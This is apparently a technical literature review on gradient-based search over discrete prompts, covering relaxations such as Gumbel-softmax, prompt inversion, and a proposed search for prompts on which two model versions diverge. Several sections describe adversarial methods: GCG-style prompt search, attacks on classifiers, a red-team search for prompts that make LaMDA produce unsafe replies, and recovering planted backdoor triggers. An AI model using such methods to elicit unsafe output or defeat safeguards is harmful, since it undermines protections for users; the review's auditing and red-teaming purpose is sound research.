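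An inaccurate gradient can waste runs on bad candidates or leave out good ones, but it can't create a false success. With 15 positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the shortlist also reduces the number of prompts tested in a sweep from 450,000 to 1,500.

On the model where no prompt had worked after rounding, this search found real prompts for 82.8% of the replies. It found them for 65% on a simpler model without attention, where using more starting prompts or a longer shortlist soon stopped helping. Even on the first model, it missed 86 replies that definitely had a real prompt. One likely reason is that it changes one word at a time and accepts only improvements, so it gets stuck when progress requires changing two words together.

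Later searches use the same idea. *BayesPrompt* (2026) describes the best-known version, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), alongside gradient descent on embeddings and random sampling of prompts. *BayesPO* (2026) combines gradients with sampling. It assigns each real prompt a probability based on how well the prompt produces the desired outputs and how natural its text is, then uses gradients to propose token changes. Samplers of this kind sometimes accept a worse prompt, so they can escape local optima where a purely greedy search would stop.

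### Drawing real prompts from a distribution

Drawing real prompts at random from the relaxed prompt, as Guo and colleagues do, can succeed where rounding fails. Rounding picks the token with the highest weight at each position, which can combine tokens that do not work together. Suppose "red ball" and "blue cube" both work but "red cube" and "blue ball" do not. If the weights are 0.55 for "red", 0.45 for "blue", 0.45 for "ball" and 0.55 for "cube", rounding gives "red cube", which fails. A random draw gives a working pair 49.5% of the time, so five draws have a 97% chance of producing at least one.

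Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, used random draws in a search for sentences that make a German–English translation model write abnormally long output. They couldn't differentiate the length of a greedy translation, so they used its logits. At each step of the translation, the search tries to lower the difference between the logit of the end-of-text token and the highest logit of any other token, taken as the first minus the second. The search didn't need a target text, which makes it closer to a divergence search than most of the experiments here.

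The relaxed prompt used Gumbel-softmax. At each position that the search could change, the original token started with a score of 1 and every other token with −1. With a vocabulary of 36,548 tokens, these scores give the original token only 0.02% of the weight, so the search effectively started from a blend of the whole vocabulary.

When the search could change every token, more than 10 of the 100 test sentences led to translations of over 100 tokens. Random substitution produced only three such translations in a million attempts. When Wang and colleagues searched over free embeddings instead, every attempt produced a translation of more than 500 tokens. They concluded that the restriction to real tokens was the bottleneck. But the search may have lost good prompts in the conversion to real tokens, or there may have been few good real prompts to find, and the comparison doesn't show which.

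Guo and colleagues kept their search much closer to the original text. They gave each original token a score of 12 or 15 and every other token 0, so with GPT-2's vocabulary the original token starts with about 76% or 98% of the weight. They optimised this distribution for 100 steps, then sampled up to 100 real texts from it and stopped at the first one that the model misclassified. In one example, replacing "camel" with "animal" in a sentence about a desert camel changed the model's prediction for a pair of sentences from contradiction to entailment.

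The method reduced GPT-2's accuracy at classifying news articles by topic from 94.8% to 6.6%. That is much better than He and Glass's result after rounding, but the task was easier because a classifier outputs one label, so the attack didn't have to produce a particular text. The 100 draws also make success much more likely. If only 3% of the draws from a distribution work, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 95%, so a high success rate doesn't mean that most draws would work.

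Texts optimised on GPT-2 also reduced BERT's accuracy on the same task from 95.1% to 8.8%, with up to 1,000 draws per text. This suggests that a prompt that disturbs one model often disturbs others. A search for prompts on which two models disagree should therefore include both models in its objective, as the surrogate J does.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) report in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that controlling the relaxation error turned a weak gradient search into an effective one. In their ablation, most of the gain came from the choice of relaxation, which sets most token weights to exactly zero, and a smaller part came from an explicit limit on entropy.

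### Recovering the original prompt

He and Glass rounded the prompt to real tokens once, at the end of the search. SODA, by Skapars and colleagues, rounds and tests the prompt after every update, so a run of 100,000 updates has 100,000 chances to find a real prompt that works. SODA uses a softmax without noise.

Their main experiment used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. They generated 10,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens and gave SODA the model's full logits for the first output token. SODA recovered the exact prompt in 79.5% of cases. It recovered 100% of prompts of up to three tokens, 98.5% of five-token prompts and 13.6% of ten-token prompts. A version of GCG recovered 11.8% overall within a similar maximum running time. Here the relaxed search did far better than the shortlist search, the reverse of He and Glass's result.

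The relaxation alone does not explain SODA's advantage. Skapars and colleagues removed its components in turn:

| Version of the search | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5% |
| Without shrinking the scores | 20.0% |
| Without resets | 44.2% |
| With Adam's usual bias correction | 45.5% |
| Relaxed prompt with none of these changes | 23.4% |
| Free embeddings with none of these changes | 24.6% |

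Adam is a standard gradient method that sets its step sizes from running averages of past gradients. A relaxed prompt with ordinary Adam did no better than free embeddings. Shrinking the scores made the largest difference. SODA multiplies every score by 0.9 after each update, so 12% of a change to a score remains after 20 updates. This probably stops a token that scored highest early on from staying highest after the rest of the prompt has changed. SODA also resets Adam's running averages every 50 updates, which makes its steps larger for a while.

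SODA's temperature of 0.05 does not by itself guarantee a sharp distribution. The output of a plain softmax depends only on the ratio of the scores to the temperature, and the search can change the scores.

Recovery fell to 3.6% when SODA had 25 tokens of greedy text instead of the logits. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because many prompts can produce the same text and the test counts only one of them as a success. Still, more information clearly helped in a separate test on prompts of up to about three tokens, where SODA recovered 16.7% from 100 output tokens and 69.0% when it also had the logit of each chosen token. This is a reason to compare the models' full probabilities during a divergence search and to use greedy text only for the final test.

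Steering the search toward readable prompts may not make it much less effective. Adding a penalty for unnatural text reduced SODA's recovery of random prompts from 79.5% to 75.3%, but slightly improved its recovery of natural prompts.

### Finding any prompt that produces a given text

Denamganaï and Subr object to exact recovery as a measure because a prompt can fail it and still produce the right output. Their own experiment accepts any prompt that makes a model write the target text. They score prompts by real greedy decoding, so their results are some of the best evidence on how well a relaxed prompt converts to a real one.

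They used two models, SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, and built 25 target texts of 20 tokens for each. They controlled the difficulty of a target by repeatedly picking a token close to the k-th most probable one, with five targets each for k = 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The targets therefore range from text close to what the model would write anyway (k = 1) to a series of unlikely tokens (k = 21).

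Their method, DLMI, starts from random scores for every token at every prompt position. Each update draws eight Gumbel-softmax samples of the prompt, runs the model, compares its predictions with the target and adjusts the scores with Adam. The main version uses teacher forcing, so only the prompt is relaxed. They tested prompts of 10 and 80 tokens after 256 and 2,048 updates, and scored each real greedy response by the length of the longest sequence it shared with the target, divided by the target's length.

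With 80-token prompts and 2,048 updates, the results were perfect or nearly perfect, depending on the model. Ten-token prompts were much harder for the small model. Averaging the individual scores that Denamganaï and Subr list for 2,048 updates gives:

| Rank k of the target's tokens | SmolLM2-135M | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
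| 21 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The large model reproduced 24 of the 25 targets exactly, and the small model reproduced only two. Low scores overstate success because a score of 0.2 requires only four matching tokens out of 20, and unrelated texts can share that many common words.

Some of the small model's failures may have been unavoidable. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts and 10^94 twenty-token responses. Each prompt has one greedy response, so almost no twenty-token response has a ten-token prompt that produces it. This argument doesn't apply to 80-token prompts, because there are about 10^376 of them, far more than there are twenty-token responses. A missing prompt also can't explain the failures in He and Glass's search, because they knew that a real prompt existed for every target.

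The prompts are gibberish. Denamganaï and Subr report their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. A model that guesses uniformly has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size. The ten-token prompts had perplexities between 1.7 million and 31 million under the large model, so it gave their tokens much lower probabilities than uniform guessing would. A divergence search without a penalty for unnatural text would probably return similar prompts, and a disagreement between models on gibberish may not matter to their users.

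### Comparison with earlier methods

Denamganaï and Subr tested three alternatives under the same scoring. REINFORCE, which samples real prompts and reinforces the better ones, performed very poorly at producing a specific 20-token text. Guo and colleagues' method, which keeps the Gumbel-softmax temperature fixed, had worked well for classification, but an adaptation of it did only slightly better than REINFORCE on this task.

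SODA did better on easy targets than on hard ones, and stopped improving after about 200 updates. The comparison may understate what SODA can do, because its runs lasted 2,048 updates, while Skapars and colleagues allowed up to 100,000. SODA restarts fully every 1,500 updates, so each run included only one full restart. In the comparison, SODA also shrank its scores by 2% per update instead of 10%.

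The ablation without teacher forcing is especially relevant to a divergence search because the model continues from its own relaxed outputs, so both the prompt and the response are relaxed. The final test still uses real tokens and greedy decoding. This version learned more slowly than the one with teacher forcing but did much better than the fixed-temperature method, especially on hard targets. Gradients through a relaxed response can therefore lead to real prompts that work.

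However, every position in that experiment had a known target token, so the objective corrected the relaxed response when it drifted from the text. A divergence search has no such target, and it may even reward drift that affects the two models differently. The ablation supports the mechanics of the method but doesn't test whether the surrogate remains accurate when the goal is to make two responses differ.

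### Why learned temperatures might help

DLMI and the fixed-temperature method differ mainly in how they set the temperature. DLMI learns a separate one for each prompt position,

τ = ε + τ₀(1 + tanh φ),

where ε is a small positive constant, τ₀ is set in advance, and the search adjusts φ along with the token scores. When τ₀ is 100, the temperature can be anywhere between about 0 and 200.

A rough calculation suggests why learning the temperature matters. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Denamganaï and Subr used, Adam typically moves a score by at most about 0.1 per update, or about 205 over 2,048 updates. Suppose one token's score rises by that much and every other score falls by the same amount. At a fixed temperature of 100 and with a vocabulary of 50,000, the leading token still has only about 0.12% of the weight, so the relaxed prompt remains far from any real prompt. With a learned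 temperature, about 30 updates in the same direction can move φ from 0 to −3, which reduces the temperature from 100 to about 0.5. The relaxed prompt can then become almost one-hot.

The learned temperatures also let some positions settle on one token while others remain blends of several. With a single temperature, sharpening one position tends to sharpen all the others, including those where the search has not yet found a good token.

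A fixed temperature of 100 gave gradients with both lower bias and lower variance than a temperature of 1, which is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that the slope of a softmax contains a factor of 1/τ, so gradients at τ = 100 are generally much smaller, and so are their absolute errors. The noise also has less effect at τ = 100, because every draw gives almost the same blend of tokens, whereas at τ = 1 each draw gives a noticeable share of the weight to a few random tokens.

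Small gradients need not slow the search, because Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size. They were a problem in *GSQ* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, where low-temperature Gumbel-softmax gradients became exponentially small. *GSQ* addressed this by using Lion, an optimiser that is less sensitive to gradient size than AdamW, a close relative of Adam.

DLMI found far better prompts than the fixed-temperature method, even though its learned temperatures gave gradients with about the same range of bias and variance as a fixed temperature of 1. The bias and variance measurements therefore do not explain why DLMI works. For a divergence search, it makes more sense to compare gradient estimators by the real divergence of the prompts they find than by bias and variance alone.

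### Soft and hard prompts with a KL objective

In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) minimised the kind of objective that a divergence search maximises. They chose a target distribution for the next token, then searched for a five-token prompt that gave the lowest KL divergence between the target and the model's prediction. They compared only one prediction, so no decoding was involved.

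Soft prompts, made of free embeddings, generally achieved a lower KL than hard prompts, made of real tokens. In hybrid prompts, which contained some of each, the KL fell as the number of soft positions increased. A search over free embeddings can therefore produce predictions that a search over real tokens does not reach with the same effort.

They searched for the hard prompts separately instead of rounding the soft ones, so the difference between the two does not measure rounding loss. Their hard search replaces each token with the one that a linear approximation predicts will reduce the KL most, whereas He and Glass computed the exact objective for 100 candidates before choosing. Some of the difference between soft and hard prompts could therefore come from a weak search over real tokens.

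Even soft prompts failed to match many target distributions. Those with very low or very high entropy were easiest to match, and those in between were hardest. The same pattern appeared in networks with random weights, so pretraining doesn't seem to cause it. Targets produced by a language model were easier to match than artificial ones with the same entropy, even when they came from a different model. In a divergence search, the two models' outputs can only differ in ways that their architectures and weights allow. A high KL may be out of reach for any prompt, so a search that levels off has not necessarily failed.

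*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also compares soft and real tokens. It searches for a 20-token suffix that produces a steering vector, a set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. The harmless test behaviour was replying in German. With soft tokens, the vectors produced German replies to 97% of 30 test prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 93% on Qwen3-1.7B. The paper identifies the search over discrete tokens as a limitation, since the soft version met the same objective better.

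Doubling the strength of the vector reduced Qwen's success rate to 70%, because some outputs were empty. An unrestricted search can push a model into states where it stops working normally. In a divergence search, one model might break down before the other. This would register as a large disagreement but show little about how the models differ in ordinary use.

### Why rounding destroyed some solutions and spared others

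He and Glass's failure may be partly due to their use of an LSTM. An LSTM passes its state through every word in order, so a small error can grow over a long prompt, whereas a transformer passes errors through a fixed number of layers however long the prompt is. But Wang and colleagues' translation model was also built from LSTMs, and some of their searches succeeded with real tokens.

Wang and colleagues had an easier target, though, because they accepted any long translation, while He and Glass needed one exact reply. A divergence search also has many acceptable results, since any real disagreement counts, so rounding should eliminate fewer of its solutions than it did for He and Glass. The risk is that the surviving disagreements are trivial, such as two phrasings of the same answer.

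Sparse weights alone didn't ensure that a solution still worked after rounding. He and Glass's weights were nearly one-hot, but their solutions still failed, which suggests that the solutions depended on the exact values of the small remaining weights. Gumbel noise discourages such solutions because each draw changes the weights, so a solution that works only at one precise blend scores poorly on average. However, SODA worked well without noise, and Guo and colleagues' method worked badly on long targets despite using it.

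Frequent testing seems to be at least as important as noise. SODA can stop at a real solution even if the relaxed prompt would later move away from it, whereas He and Glass rounded their prompts only after the optimisation finished. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment while testing the rounded prompt after every update. Doing so would help show whether the relaxation caused the failures or the search passed real solutions without testing them.

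A longer prompt gives the search more possible solutions, which probably explains why 80 tokens worked better than 10 for Denamganaï and Subr, but it also makes random draws less reliable. If every position gives its intended token 90% of the weight, a draw produces the whole intended prompt 35% of the time with 10 tokens, but only about once in 4,600 draws with 80. Long prompts therefore need either very sharp weights or many different token combinations that work.

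Model size could matter too. Backour found that larger networks come closer to treating a blend of tokens as one of those tokens. If that token is also the one with the most weight, rounding changes little, which would fit the better results on SmolLM3-3B. This explanation is speculative, and the evidence on size is mixed. Skapars and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters was about as easy to invert as one with 85 million, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 was harder to invert than the 0.5-billion version for prompts of four or more tokens.

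A search may also be able to avoid rounding token by token. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) first learns a soft prompt of 128 vectors, then gets the model to put the vectors into words by asking it to repeat its system prompt. The method builds the description one sentence at a time and scores each partial description as a real prompt. In a divergence search, this could turn a soft prompt into readable text, but only if the description still makes the models disagree. It might not if the disagreement depends on an exact string, such as a backdoor trigger.

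### When the search finds nothing

Skapars and colleagues acknowledge that when a search fails, the prompt may not exist, it may have a different length, or the search may have missed it. For a tiny model that predicted the spelling of the next word, He and Glass removed this uncertainty by running all of the roughly 1.3 billion possible six-character inputs. This proved that none of 18,000 random strings was a possible output. The same approach is infeasible for an ordinary vocabulary.

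Wang and colleagues used formal verification instead. They expressed greedy decoding, including the argmax, as exact constraints and gave them to a solver that can prove that no solution exists. For a small model that reads handwritten digits, the solver proved that very small changes to an image could not lengthen the output. With larger changes, it often reached its 30-minute limit without an answer.

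For larger models, a more practical approach is to measure how often the search finds prompts that are known to exist. SODA found about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 updates, so Skapars and colleagues treat a failed search of that length as grounds for 90% confidence that no four-token prompt exists. That conclusion depends on how likely such a prompt was before the search. A failed search lowers a prior probability of 50% to about 9%, but a prior of 90% only to about 47%.

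A divergence search could use the same kind of test. Researchers could train copies of a model to respond differently to a set of known prompts, then count how many of those differences the search finds. Skapars and colleagues ran a similar test when they used SODA to recover six planted triggers from a backdoored model, each in under 1,000 updates. But they started from the model's outputs, and a divergence search would have to find the triggers without them.

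## Experiments that pass gradients through the generated response

Most of the searches described so far relaxed the prompt but not the response. Evidence on gradients that travel back through generated tokens is harder to find. Denamganaï and Subr's run without teacher forcing found working prompts this way, but it used a target text to correct every token. Other researchers have sent gradients through generated tokens to train translation models, test a chatbot's safety and solve packing problems.

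### Relaxed greedy decoding in translation and entity recognition

Goyal and colleagues tried the soft argmax on two tasks, with a small LSTM for each. The first was German entity recognition, which means marking which words belong to the name of a person, a place or something similar. Its metric, the F1 score, combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model found. The second task was German–English translation, measured by BLEU, which is based on how much a translation overlaps with a human one. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

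| Earlier tokens the model received in training | Entity recognition (F1) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ones only (baseline) | 53.32 | 19.11 |
| Correct ones mixed with its own greedy choices | 54.83 | 19.85 |
| Correct ones mixed with soft tokens, fixed temperature | 55.88 | 20.28 |
| Correct ones mixed with soft tokens, annealed temperature | 56.33 | 20.18 |

The best soft-token results beat the baseline by 3.0 points of F1 and 1.2 of BLEU. Much of that improvement came from training the model on its own outputs, which needs no relaxation. The soft tokens added a further 1.5 points of F1 and 0.4 of BLEU. Each figure comes from the restart that did best on validation data, so the smaller differences may be noise. On the validation data for entity recognition, the fixed temperature scored slightly higher than the annealed one, 51.65 against 51.43.

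All of these runs started with the correct earlier tokens and replaced them with the model's own outputs more and more often. A prompt search has no correct response to mix in, so the test in which the model always received its own soft outputs as input is more relevant. For entity recognition, this gave an F1 of 54.83, which was above the baseline but no better than mixing in hard choices. For translation, training became unstable. Goyal and colleagues suspect the size of the search space was responsible, since translation had 32,000 possible outputs per step, compared with 10 for entity recognition.

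A modern language model's vocabulary is at least as large as the one in the translation task, which is a bad sign for relaxed rollouts. But a prompt search avoids one likely source of the instability because it uses a model that already generates coherent text. A translation model that is fed its own outputs from the start of training receives nonsense early on.

### What changes when the weights are frozen

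Success in training doesn't show that the soft argmax works for prompt search, because training can adapt the weights to soft tokens. Training also only has to produce weights that work well under ordinary decoding, so inaccuracies in the relaxed rollouts don't matter once it ends. Prompt search, by contrast, keeps the model fixed and relies on the surrogate to rank prompts for it.

A more recent experiment separates useful training from accurate rollouts. Fahes and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on school-level maths problems, using random blends of the correct tokens and soft tokens as input. They then decoded with real tokens, with soft tokens, or with an equal mixture of the two. The percentages of correct answers were:

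| Decoding | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on blends |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.70 | 48.52 |
| Equal mixture of greedy and soft tokens | 43.99 | 46.50 |
| Soft tokens | 41.62 | 43.31 |

For the ordinary model, replacing greedy tokens with soft ones lowered the score by 3.1 points. Fine-tuning on soft tokens improved both kinds of decoding but widened the gap to 5.2 points. Training on soft tokens can therefore improve a model without making its relaxed rollouts a closer match to greedy decoding.

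Fahes and colleagues blocked gradients through the soft tokens, so the improvement didn't come from those gradients either. Using the model's top token in place of the soft token in each blend worked almost as well, at 48.35. Goyal and colleagues did not test soft inputs with the gradient blocked, so it is unclear how much of their extra 1.5 points came from assigning credit to earlier choices and how much from the changed inputs.

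Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, also found that training with soft tokens and decoding with real ones worked best. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason in soft tokens before answering. They note that a noiseless soft-token response is a deterministic, differentiable function of the prompt, so backpropagation through every step is possible in principle. In practice, computational demands had limited an earlier method of this kind to six steps.

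Their solution was to add random noise to each soft token and use REINFORCE, which scales to hundreds of tokens. If s_t is the clean soft token at step t and n_t is the noisy version that the model actually received, then

log-probability of n_t = −‖n_t − s_t‖² / (2σ²) + constant,

where σ is the size of the noise. After a rollout, the noisy tokens are fixed inputs, so the model can process them all in one parallel pass and find out how each s_t depends on whatever the researcher wants to adjust. Butt and colleagues adjusted the weights. A divergence search could adjust the prompt in the same way and would need much less memory than full backpropagation, but it would inherit the high variance of REINFORCE.

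### Searching for prompts through a four-token response

The experiment by Wichers and colleagues is the closest to a divergence search because they froze the model, used no target text and updated only the prompt. To test a dialogue model's safety, they searched for prompts whose responses a safety classifier would rate as unsafe. The model was a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA, which also served as the classifier. They used Gumbel-softmax for both the prompt and the response, and passed the resulting soft tokens directly to the classifier.

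Each method produced 200 six-token prompts. The gradient searches used four response tokens, and the final test used 15 greedily decoded tokens. The success rate is the share of prompts that were unique and led to a response with an unsafe score above 0.9. An independent 8-billion-parameter classifier, trained on human safety ratings, also classified the responses.

| Method | Training classifier | Independent classifier | Independent classifier, response only |
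|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient search | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| With a penalty for unnatural prompts | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Classifier sees only the response during the search | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Reinforcement learning, no gradient through the response | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

In the first two columns of figures, the classifiers evaluated the response together with the prompt. In the last column, the independent classifier evaluated the response without the prompt.

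The basic method's result of 0.71 is weak evidence that gradients through a response are useful. Its classifier received both the prompt and the response, so the gradient could reach the prompt without passing through the response. Wichers and colleagues noticed that this sometimes led the search to prompts that triggered the classifier even though the response was harmless. When the independent classifier judged only the response, the basic method did no better than reinforcement learning.

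Hiding the prompt from the classifier forces the entire gradient to pass through the response. The search then succeeded for 57% of prompts on the response-only measure, against 12% for reinforcement learning. This is the study's best evidence that such gradients can lead to real prompts that work. However, the appendix indicates that this version used hard response tokens throughout the search, with the softmax supplying only the gradient. The result is therefore stronger evidence for a straight-through estimator than for a rollout of soft tokens.

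That version's increase from 0.24 to 0.42 between the two classifiers is also less impressive than it looks. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it overfitted less because it couldn't use shortcuts through the prompt. This is plausible, but the search optimised the training classifier's score with a fixed word in place of the prompt, while the 0.24 comes from the same classifier given the real prompt. The table has no success rate for the objective that the search optimised.

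The success rate of the version with a penalty for unnatural prompts fell only slightly when the classifier changed. That version also left German tokens out of the vocabulary, so the penalty may not be the only reason. Choosing settings for the gradient search took about 500 to 1,000 trial runs per method, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well it would work on a new model without tuning.

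### Three mismatches between the search and the test

The drop from 0.71 to 0.33 is easy to mistake for a relaxation gap. Both figures describe real prompts and real greedy responses, so the drop measures only the disagreement between two classifiers. Separating the different errors would take four success rates for the same rounded prompts:

| Response | Classifier | Success rate of the basic method |
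|---|---|---|
| Four soft tokens | Training | Not measured |
| Four greedy tokens | Training | Not measured |
| Fifteen greedy tokens | Training | 0.71 |
| Fifteen greedy tokens | Independent | 0.33 |

Comparing four soft tokens with four greedy ones would measure the relaxation gap in the response, although some of the gap would come from the Gumbel noise rather than the blending. Extending the greedy response from 4 to 15 tokens would measure the effect of length. Neither result is available. The only available result is the drop from changing classifiers, which is 38 percentage points.

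The 0.71 puts a loose limit on the other losses, since at most 29% of the prompts failed because of rounding, soft tokens, response length, duplication or a search that never found a good prompt. The relaxation could have caused a larger loss than this only if the longer responses made up for some of it.

The evidence on length is also hard to interpret. Wichers and colleagues tested four combinations of lengths with the version that hid the prompt from the classifier:

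| Prompt tokens | Response tokens in the search | Success rate, response only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.85 |

Longer prompts and responses did better overall, but the two lengths mostly increased together, and each combination of lengths had its own tuned settings. The last two rows differ only in prompt length, so a longer response can't explain the improvement between them. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of length are not well understood.

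A mismatch in length would affect a divergence search differently. A safety classifier's output can change when a response continues, because the later words change the meaning. But greedy decoding never revises earlier tokens, so if two models' greedy responses differ within the first four tokens, they still differ after 15. The difference can become trivial as the responses continue, for example if both give the same answer in different words.

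The more serious risk is missing differences that start late. If two responses that have matched so far have a 5% chance of diverging at each token, they would differ within four tokens on 19% of prompts and within 15 tokens on 54%. On about two thirds of the prompts where the 15-token responses differ, there would be no flip in the first four tokens. A four-token search might still detect some of these prompts from smaller differences in the early probabilities, but the earlier examples of flips showed that such differences can be a poor guide.

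A divergence is a formula rather than a trained model, so it has no exact counterpart to classifier error. But it can still be high for the wrong reason, for example when two equivalent answers are offset by one word. As with the classifier, the remedy would be to evaluate the final prompts with a measure that the search did not optimise, such as a third model's judgement of whether the two responses mean the same thing.

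### Longer rollouts and the noise in their gradients

Four tokens is a very short response, but memory and noise both make longer ones difficult. In their work on packing problems, El Harzli and Cao backpropagated through rollouts of 400 to 10,000 steps, but their transformer had only two layers and attended to a tenth of the earlier positions. They also used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. A prompt search could use checkpointing too, but each step would still take far more memory and computation with a full-sized language model.

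The method tried to improve a solution found by SCIP, an open-source solver. El Harzli and Cao gave the method the same total time as SCIP running alone. It found a better solution than SCIP in 58% of runs with 400 variables, 90% with 1,000 and 100% with 10,000, although at the largest size SCIP had found nothing better than a score of zero. These results show that gradients through a long autoregressive rollout can be useful, at least when each step has just two options.

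The experiments do not show that the smooth surrogate was accurate. They used a straight-through estimator with Gumbel noise, so the forward pass contained only 0s and 1s. The search also checked a real candidate after each of up to 2,000 updates and kept the best, which would produce some improvements even with a mediocre gradient.

The toy run with "red" and "blue" supports El Harzli and Cao's reason for preferring Gumbel-softmax to a plain softmax. They did not run their method with a plain softmax, though, so their experiments don't show how much the Gumbel noise helped.

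The noise makes the slope vary, and they calculate by how much for a choice between two tokens. If q is the average slope of the Gumbel-softmax at low temperature τ, then the average squared slope is about q/(6τ). As τ falls, the average slope stays finite, but the slope's variance grows in proportion to 1/τ.

For a margin of 2, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average slope takes about 180 draws at τ = 0.5, the temperature used in the experiments, and about 1,500 at τ = 0.1. When a gradient passes through two soft tokens, their slopes multiply. If both tokens have a margin of 2 and independent noise, the same precision takes about 700 draws at τ = 0.5 and about 25,000 at τ = 0.1. Straight-through estimators with Gumbel noise use the same slope in the backward pass, so they have this problem too.

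In practice, searches can make progress with much noisier gradients, because the errors partly average out over many updates. Still, a plain softmax avoids Gumbel noise, which is a practical reason to prefer it for long responses under greedy decoding. Another reason is that Gumbel noise imitates sampling, which greedy decoding does not do.

Some evidence also suggests that gradients through a rollout help a search make large jumps. El Harzli and Cao took 73 points from one run with 400 variables and improved each by ordinary gradient ascent directly on the variables. This produced 45 different end points, the best of which scored 1,971.8, compared with 1,931.3 from the original solution. Large jumps would help a divergence search that is stuck but make the result of each update harder to predict.

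### Gumbel-softmax against a supervised loss

The relaxation did worse than another training method in a direct comparison. Bo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained one model to write a helpful prompt for each question and another to answer the question. The base models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The generated text is a prompt rather than a response, but the obstacle is the same because the gradient has to pass through tokens that one model writes and another uses.

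Gumbel-softmax made it possible to backpropagate the error in the answer through the generated prompt. The alternative was to sample several prompts, keep those that led to correct answers, and train the prompt-writing model to imitate them with a supervised loss. The supervised loss performed significantly better.

Bo and colleagues conjecture that the difference arises because the supervised loss uses real prompts and avoids an intermediate softening step. They later attribute the poor result to bias in the Gumbel-softmax gradient, which could steer the writer towards prompts that differ from the best real ones. They did not measure the bias, so this explanation is also a conjecture.

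The two methods differed in more than their gradient estimators. The supervised method learned from real prompts that had already passed a test, while Gumbel-softmax had to find good prompts by following its gradient. This filtering could explain the supervised method's advantage even if the relaxed gradient had no bias. The generated prompts were also long enough to contain several instructions, so noise had more steps to accumulate than in a six-token prompt. Using Gumbel-softmax to propose prompts and then filtering them with the same test would help separate these explanations.

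A supervised version of a divergence search is easy to construct and needs no soft tokens. A prompt-writing model would generate many real prompts, and both models under comparison would answer them greedily. The prompt-writing model would then be trained to imitate the prompts that caused the largest differences between their answers. Because this method needs some successes to imitate, it would probably fail on a backdoor whose trigger the prompt-writing model never produces by chance. Gradients are most valuable in that situation, provided they contain some signal before the trigger is complete.

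### From these objectives to a divergence

These experiments rewarded correct translations, a classifier's output, a packing score or correct answers. Each objective scored one generated sequence, so none of the experiments maximised a divergence, which compares two.

The relaxation error could be smaller when comparing two nearly identical versions of a model, because they should respond to soft tokens in similar ways and many of the errors would cancel. But a search that maximises the difference between the versions tends to find prompts where the errors do not cancel, as in the toy run.

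Choosing the prompt with the highest surrogate value can make modest errors look like a large effect. Suppose 1,000 candidate prompts all have a real divergence of 0.10, and the surrogate adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest surrogate value would be about 0.26 on average, although the chosen prompt is no better than the others. The basic method of Wichers and colleagues had the same problem because it favoured prompts on which its training classifier was wrong.

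The results of Fahes and colleagues also suggest a test for a divergence search that takes little compute. The gradient of the surrogate J can reach the prompt directly, as it could in their basic classifier, so a search could find good prompts even if the gradient through the response added little more than noise. Researchers could run the same search twice, once with the full gradient and once with the gradient blocked at the soft tokens, as Fahes and colleagues did in training. If both versions find equally large differences between real greedy responses, the search can omit the gradient through the response, which takes the most compute.

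## Evidence from comparing models: near-ties, divergence and changed text

Even a perfectly accurate relaxation would be of little use if the prompts with the highest divergence were not the ones on which two models produce different text under greedy decoding. Several groups have evidence on this from comparing models for other reasons. None used a softmax surrogate, so their results concern the search objective and not the relaxation gap.

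### Prompts on the border between two tokens

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which a tiny change to a model alters its output, so that customers of an online model could check whether the provider had quietly modified it. They call a prompt a border input if two or more tokens tie for the highest logit at the first position of the response.

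Their analysis asks how easily someone who samples first tokens could detect a small change in the weights. The answer depends on a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR² = hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h / τ²,

where h is the direction of the change in the weights. J is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each logit changes with each weight. Σ is the covariance matrix of the token probabilities, and it enters through the Fisher information, which measures how much a sample reveals about a change in the distribution it came from.

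With only two candidate tokens, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)c²/τ², where p is the probability of one token and c is the rate at which the change moves the difference between their logits. Setting c to 1 gives:

| Temperature | Exact tie | Margin 0.1 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 19.7 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 | almost 0 |

As τ approaches zero, the ratio goes to zero if one token is clearly ahead, but at a tie it goes to infinity for almost every direction of change. Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition.

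The result also applies to gradient-based prompt search, which they don't discuss. If two models differ by a small weight change of size ε, the KL divergence between their first-token distributions is about ε²/2 times SNR². For nearly identical models, searching for high KL at low temperature therefore amounts to searching for near-ties, where greedy choices flip. At τ = 1, the KL is only 2.4 times as large at a tie as at a margin of 2, so the ranking of prompts depends mostly on how strongly the weight change affects each one. This fits the earlier example of prompts A and B, in which the prompt with the flip ranked first only at low temperature.

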